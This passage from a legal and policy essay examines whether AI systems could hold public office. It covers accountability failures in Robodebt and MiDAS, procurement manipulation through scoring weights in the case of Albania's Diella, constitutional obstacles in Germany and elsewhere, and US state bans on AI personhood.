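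The outcomes in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands give little support to the responsibility gap as Matthias described it. Courts and inquiries could trace the main errors to people, because people had chosen to average incomes, to treat silence as an admission of fraud and to demand the whole allowance back. But these cases are poor tests of his argument, because the systems behaved as their makers expected, and Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules. A better test would be a language model that undervalued back injuries for reasons its developer could not find.

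Even so, very few individuals received any legal penalty. This was largely because of the law, through qualified immunity in Michigan, the state's immunity in the Netherlands and the rules of evidence in Australia. The division of work also contributed. Stephen Geskey, who headed the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the automated fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The director said she had not known of any problems with the system. An agency that used clerks instead of computers could have divided knowledge and authority in the same way.

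The reply that deployers are responsible best matches who paid. Governments paid in all three countries and could not avoid it by blaming the software. But "those who deploy it" can mean a minister, a department, a project manager and two contractors, each of whom can blame another, as happened in Michigan. The reply would be easier to apply if a statute required one named person to approve the system and every change to it. The Michigan director came close to this role because her name appeared on the fraud forms as the person who had authorised them, but she still received immunity.

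Blame moved down from ministers but, at least in court, did not reach junior staff. Lawson dismissed the claims against three managers who had worked on collections and related tasks because they had not approved the forms or policies at issue, and one of them had no power to stop collection. The two Australians against whom the commission made findings were senior, but both ranked below a department head.

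That is only mildly reassuring, because MiDAS decided its automatic cases without any clerk. The danger Elish describes is greatest where someone signs each decision without enough time to check it. If Nora Keller's town has an official sign 500 refusals a day, every letter carries the official's name but not the names of the people who chose the software and set the workload. A court that asked who had real control, as Lawson did, would look past the signature, but a manager or a newspaper might still blame the official.

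### Can anyone bribe an AI official?

Rama's main argument for Diella was that it would end corruption in public tenders. The argument has some merit, because an evaluator who scores road bids may want money, a better job or a favour for her brother, while a program has no such motives. A program can also apply the same criteria to every bidder, and if the agency keeps the version it used, auditors can rerun the bids to check whether they get the same result. But the program has nothing to gain or lose, so it cannot be punished any more than it can be bribed.

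A Tirana editor replies in European Western Balkans' *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma* that corruption moves to the people who control the system. Officials could build in a bias towards favoured companies, and software trained on past awards could reproduce past favouritism. The government could then present the result as objective mathematics or blame an "algorithmic glitch". The article is a polemic against Rama and offers no evidence that anyone has manipulated Diella, but the three bids for forty kilometres of road show how such manipulation could work. The prices and quality judgements stay the same in every row below, and only the weights change.

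| Weight of price / quality | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 83.6 | Alder |
| 60 / 40 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 85.2 | Birch |
| 30 / 70 | 72.0 | 87.3 | 87.6 | Cedar |

Each company wins under one of the weightings, and the program calculates the scores correctly every time. An official who can guess roughly what the companies will bid can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, and can defend any of the three choices in public. If a language model scored the engineering plans, its instructions would be even harder to check, because an instruction to value "local experience" could favour one bidder without naming it.

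Rigging an automated procurement system is harder if the agency publishes the scoring weights before anyone bids, freezes the system's version and records who changes its instructions. With these precautions, automation could reduce corruption by limiting the opportunity to a few people whom auditors can watch. Without them, it could make corruption worse, because a company that bribes the person who configures a national system may win every road contract for years, rather than the single contract it would win by bribing one evaluator.

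The Dutch ruling on immunity suggests a further limit to the anti-corruption argument. Criminal law deals relatively well with officials who take money, because prosecutors can point to a payment and a motive, but it deals badly with officials who install a harmful system believing that it serves the public. An honest AI official might reduce corruption, but the harm from Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch repayment demands did not depend on anyone taking a bribe.

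## Could the law be changed to let an AI system hold office?

To make Diella a real minister, Albania would have to do more than issue a decree. It would have to give the system legal personhood or find a substitute for it, make the system eligible for office, arrange a valid appointment and oath, provide for its removal, and decide who pays for its mistakes. Ordinary statutes could do much of this, but in most countries the rest would need a constitutional amendment. In Germany, some of it may not be possible even by amendment.

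### Five changes to the law

Legislatures create companies by statute and could probably create AI persons the same way. Albania's constitution requires the votes of three-fifths of all deputies to change a legal code. Adding AI personhood to the Civil Code would therefore take 84 of 140 votes, two more than Rama's cabinet won in September 2025.

A legislature could also make the office, rather than the AI system, the legal person, as Britain did with the Public Trustee, and provide that a named system performs its functions. The office could then own property and defend lawsuits even though the system had no rights. But nobody would hold the post, so this would fall short of making the system a minister.

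Eligibility is harder to change in Albania, because ministers must qualify for election to parliament, and changing that rule takes the votes of two-thirds of all deputies, or 94. The US Congress could remove the word "individual" from its employment statutes by an ordinary majority, although a court might still find that the Constitution assumes a human officer. Germany's Basic Law has no eligibility rule for ministers to amend, so the obstacle there is its principle of democracy.

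The bodies that appoint ministers could put a program's name on the usual documents, but the law would still require an oath. Only Britain could abolish that requirement by an ordinary Act of Parliament. In the United States, abolishing it would take a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states.

Removal is mostly a practical problem. A president can dismiss an AI system by decree, but the decree achieves little if a supplier controls the servers. A statute could require the supplier to deposit a copy with the state and bar the supplier from withdrawing or altering the system. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not stop the president from removing an AI system that headed an agency.

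For liability, a statute could make the state pay for whatever the system does, or require insurance. That would compensate victims but punish nobody.

| Change | Albania | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | statute | statute | statute | statute |
| Eligibility for ministerial office | amendment | statute, unless the Constitution implies a human | perhaps impossible | statute |
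| Abolition of the oath | amendment | amendment | amendment | statute |
| Removal and liability | statute | statute, within the limits of *Slaughter* | statute | statute |

### Germany's chain of legitimacy

Article 20 of the Basic Law provides that all state authority comes from the people. Since the 1950s the Federal Constitutional Court has developed this into a requirement that an unbroken chain connect the people to everyone who exercises state power in an office. The Zurich law professor Kley, in *Kontexte der Demokratie*, quotes the Court's definition of that power as all official action that has the character of a decision. Software that only advises an official therefore seems to fall outside the requirement.

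Suppose an official in the federal transport ministry refuses an airline a permit. Voters elected the parliament, which elected the chancellor, who chose the minister, who appointed the official. The Court calls this chain personal legitimation. It also requires substantive legitimation, meaning the official must be able to act on the government's behalf and under its instructions. The government can then answer to parliament for the refusal.

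In a 1995 decision on staff participation in Schleswig-Holstein, the Court applied the doctrine to bodies in which only some members have full personal legitimation. It required those members to make up most of the majority behind any decision. If the same rule applied to software, a panel of five such humans and two AI systems would break it whenever a four-to-three majority consisted of two humans and both systems. A panel of six such humans and one system would always comply.

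### Would an AI official break the chain?

A defender of AI officials can argue from the doctrine's purpose, which the Court describes as giving the people effective influence over the exercise of state power. Suppose the transport minister formally appoints an AI system to decide permit applications, gives it written instructions and can change them at any time. The appointment provides the personal link. The substantive link might be stronger than with a human official, because the system would apply a new instruction to every case the same day, while a human might misunderstand it or quietly resist.

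The Court has also relaxed the doctrine when it was inconvenient. Kley lists water associations, chambers of notaries and a film-funding agency, whose legitimacy the Court accepted on other grounds even though the chain was incomplete. He complains that the Court's criteria for accepting such substitutes remain unclear. He calls the chain a superfluous theoretical superstructure and compares it to the way monarchs passed a God-given title down a dynasty. Since the Court has accepted substitutes for these bodies, the defender can ask for one here.

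The argument against changing the law is that an AI system would have to make decisions its instructions don't settle. An instruction to refuse permits to "unreliable" airlines leaves open which airlines count as unreliable, and an AI system decides that according to its training. Fadavian (2018), in *Chancen und Grenzen der algorithmischen Verwaltung im demokratischen Verfassungsstaat*, warns that excessive faith in data shifts the power to decide from the people towards those who program the algorithm, supply its data and determine how officials may interpret its results. Nobody elected or appointed these people. Fadavian also holds that a decision must be traceable to a natural person whom those affected can hold to account.

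The defender can correctly reply that universities shape the judgement of human officials and that nobody elects professors either. But a university cannot change how a thousand serving officials decide by sending out an update.

The argument against an AI official is stronger when the official has real choices to make. It is weaker if the state trains the system itself, fixes the version and leaves it little to decide, but there is then little reason to create one. An AI minister would be harder to defend than an AI official. Under the Basic Law, ministers run their departments independently within the chancellor's guidelines, so nobody would give the system detailed instructions.

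### What no amendment can change

The German legislature can amend most of the Basic Law with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, bars amendments affecting some subjects, including the protection of human dignity in Article 1 and the principles in Article 20. The Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates this clause.

Dignity may be a second obstacle. *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung* (Mund 2022) derives an individual right to a human decision from both fundamental rights and the Basic Law's rules on how the state is organised. To the extent that this right rests on dignity, an amendment could not remove it entirely.

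Germany's eternity clause protects principles, not every detail of the Constitutional Court's case law. In a 1970 decision on secret surveillance, the Court allowed an amendment that modified protected principles for a special situation without abandoning them. On that reasoning, the Court might uphold an amendment that let an AI system decide a narrow class of permits, with an appeal to a human, but it would very probably strike down one that opened the chancellorship to AI. Germans could in theory adopt a new constitution under Article 146, though scholars dispute whether the eternity clause would still bind them.

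Article 12 of the state of Bremen's 1947 constitution is unusually direct: "Man outranks technology and machines" (translated by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer). A court could easily cite that sentence against an AI senator (Bremen's term for a minister), but it binds only Bremen.

Few other constitutions seem to forbid the change altogether. France and Italy protect their republican form of government from amendment, but a republic with an AI minister would arguably still be a republic. Britain's Parliament cannot bind its successors, so no statute there could permanently rule out an AI minister.

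### Europe drops the electronic person

The best-known proposal for AI personhood, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was much more modest than its reputation. This non-binding resolution asked the European Commission to consider six ways of paying for damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last was to give at least the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also said that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human.

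Even this met strong resistance. Out-Law News quotes an objection that giving a tool the status of a person would probably demote humankind "to the rank of a machine".

The European Parliament soon abandoned the idea. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. If victims cannot trace the error, the law can make everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a blog post from the Brussels university VUB, argues that this was a mistake because personality would strengthen liability.

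Neither resolution dealt with public office. An insured electronic person would have been in much the same position as a company, which can pay damages but cannot become a minister.

### American states ban AI personhood

In the United States, legislatures have gone further and prohibited AI personhood in advance. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, treats Idaho's 2022 statute as the first of these. It describes how the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves the status of existing companies and towns.

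North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed similar laws, and legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026), a governmental entity may not grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. A Utah governor who tried to appoint a program to a post that only a person can hold would conflict with that rule. The rule does not stop an agency from using the program to make decisions, because a tool does not need personhood.

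Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that Ohio's bill would keep AI out of decision-making roles in companies. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The ban would stop an Ohio company from doing what Samruk-Kazyna did with SKAI, but it would not apply to a ministry.

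In Oklahoma, the sponsor of another bill said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The state's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates the legal force of such laws when it objects that they close the question permanently. AI Frontiers argues more carefully that repeal can be politically difficult, and that the laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

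A constitutional ban would last longer. In March 2026 Minnesota legislators proposed asking voters to amend the state constitution to deny AI the right to free speech (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). That proposal did not concern public office either.

### Reserving decisions for humans

Lawmakers are less united on whether AI should make administrative decisions. Italy's AI law of September 2025 leaves them to humans, but an Austrian draft would let AI issue binding ones without a human. The campaign group epicenter.works objects in *AVG*, its commentary on the draft, that the bill leaves the permitted uses to government regulations and shifts the risk of errors onto the people affected. If Austria passes it in that form, ministers rather than parliament would decide how far automation goes.

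The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to this when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi recorded a narrower point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text of the Shenzhen agreement, it is unclear whether a human must approve each strike or need only switch the system on, and neither government could easily prove a breach.

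### The case for AI office-holders

The argument from speed has some constitutional support. Fadavian points out that German law requires administrative procedures to be simple, suitable and quick, and that the Constitutional Court has called for an effective and capable administration. A procedure that met this standard ten years ago may not meet it now. Fadavian uses this to argue for better tools, but someone who believes that an AI system would run a permit office faster and more consistently than any human could use it to argue for letting the system do so.

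In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes evaluating an AI judge by its work. If its written opinions persuade expert readers at least as well as those of human judges, and engineers can protect it from tampering, he thinks people should in principle accept it as a judge. In his view, how it reached an opinion would matter no more than what goes on inside a human judge's head.

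Volokh's test suits judges better than ministers because a judge has to justify a result under existing law. A transport minister also decides whether a region needs a road more than a hospital, which a panel of experts cannot settle by comparing essays.

A third argument addresses the objection that nobody can punish an AI official. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers summarises, argue that it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, because the legal system could then hold them accountable. A system with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, and a court could take these away, whether or not the system was conscious. Nobody knows whether this would work. The risk of losing assets would give an AI official a reason to obey the law, but its need for them would also give it a reason to take bribes.

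### The case against

Voters might consent to an AI minister by electing a party that had named the system in its manifesto and published its test results. That consent would be harder to sustain after the election, because the supplier may replace the version that voters approved. Fadavian's objection would also apply even if the system worked well. Democracy gives people the freedom to run their own affairs, even badly, rather than a guarantee of correct decisions. A state that permits only what an algorithm rates as sensible has taken that freedom away.

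Even good data can mislead a system that doesn't know how they were recorded. Fadavian gives the example of Switzerland, where about 44,500 residents are registered with a birthday of 1 January, compared with roughly 20,000 for each other day. Officials assign that date to migrants whose real birthday they do not know. Anyone who used the register to forecast spending on birthday presents and the resulting tax revenue would get a precise but wrong answer. A human minister could make the same mistake, but her staff know how the register works and can tell her.

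In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the results improve, because people can no longer take part in the process or understand it. A right of appeal helps the airline contest the loss of its permit, but it does much less for citizens who think the permit policy itself is wrong and want to change the minister's mind.

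The most serious objection is that whoever controls the model could control the offices it holds. Suppose a cabinet of fifteen decides by majority, and eight members run on the same company's model. One update could change the majority without an election, a resignation or a vote. AI Frontiers describes a similar danger in elections, where a company could create very large numbers of digital persons with a right to vote. Rozenshtein also warns of a president who steers every agency through one model, though voters would at least have chosen that president.

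A law could reduce this risk by requiring different suppliers, public ownership of the model or a parliamentary vote on each update. These safeguards would be worth having for any powerful government system, but they would also give humans more of the control that the AI minister was supposed to exercise.

An AI system can work with the same speed, consistency and skill whether it holds the office itself or a minister uses it under a statute that attributes its decisions to her. Appointing the system as minister adds only that no human holds the post, so supporters of appointing it need to show that this is an improvement in itself.
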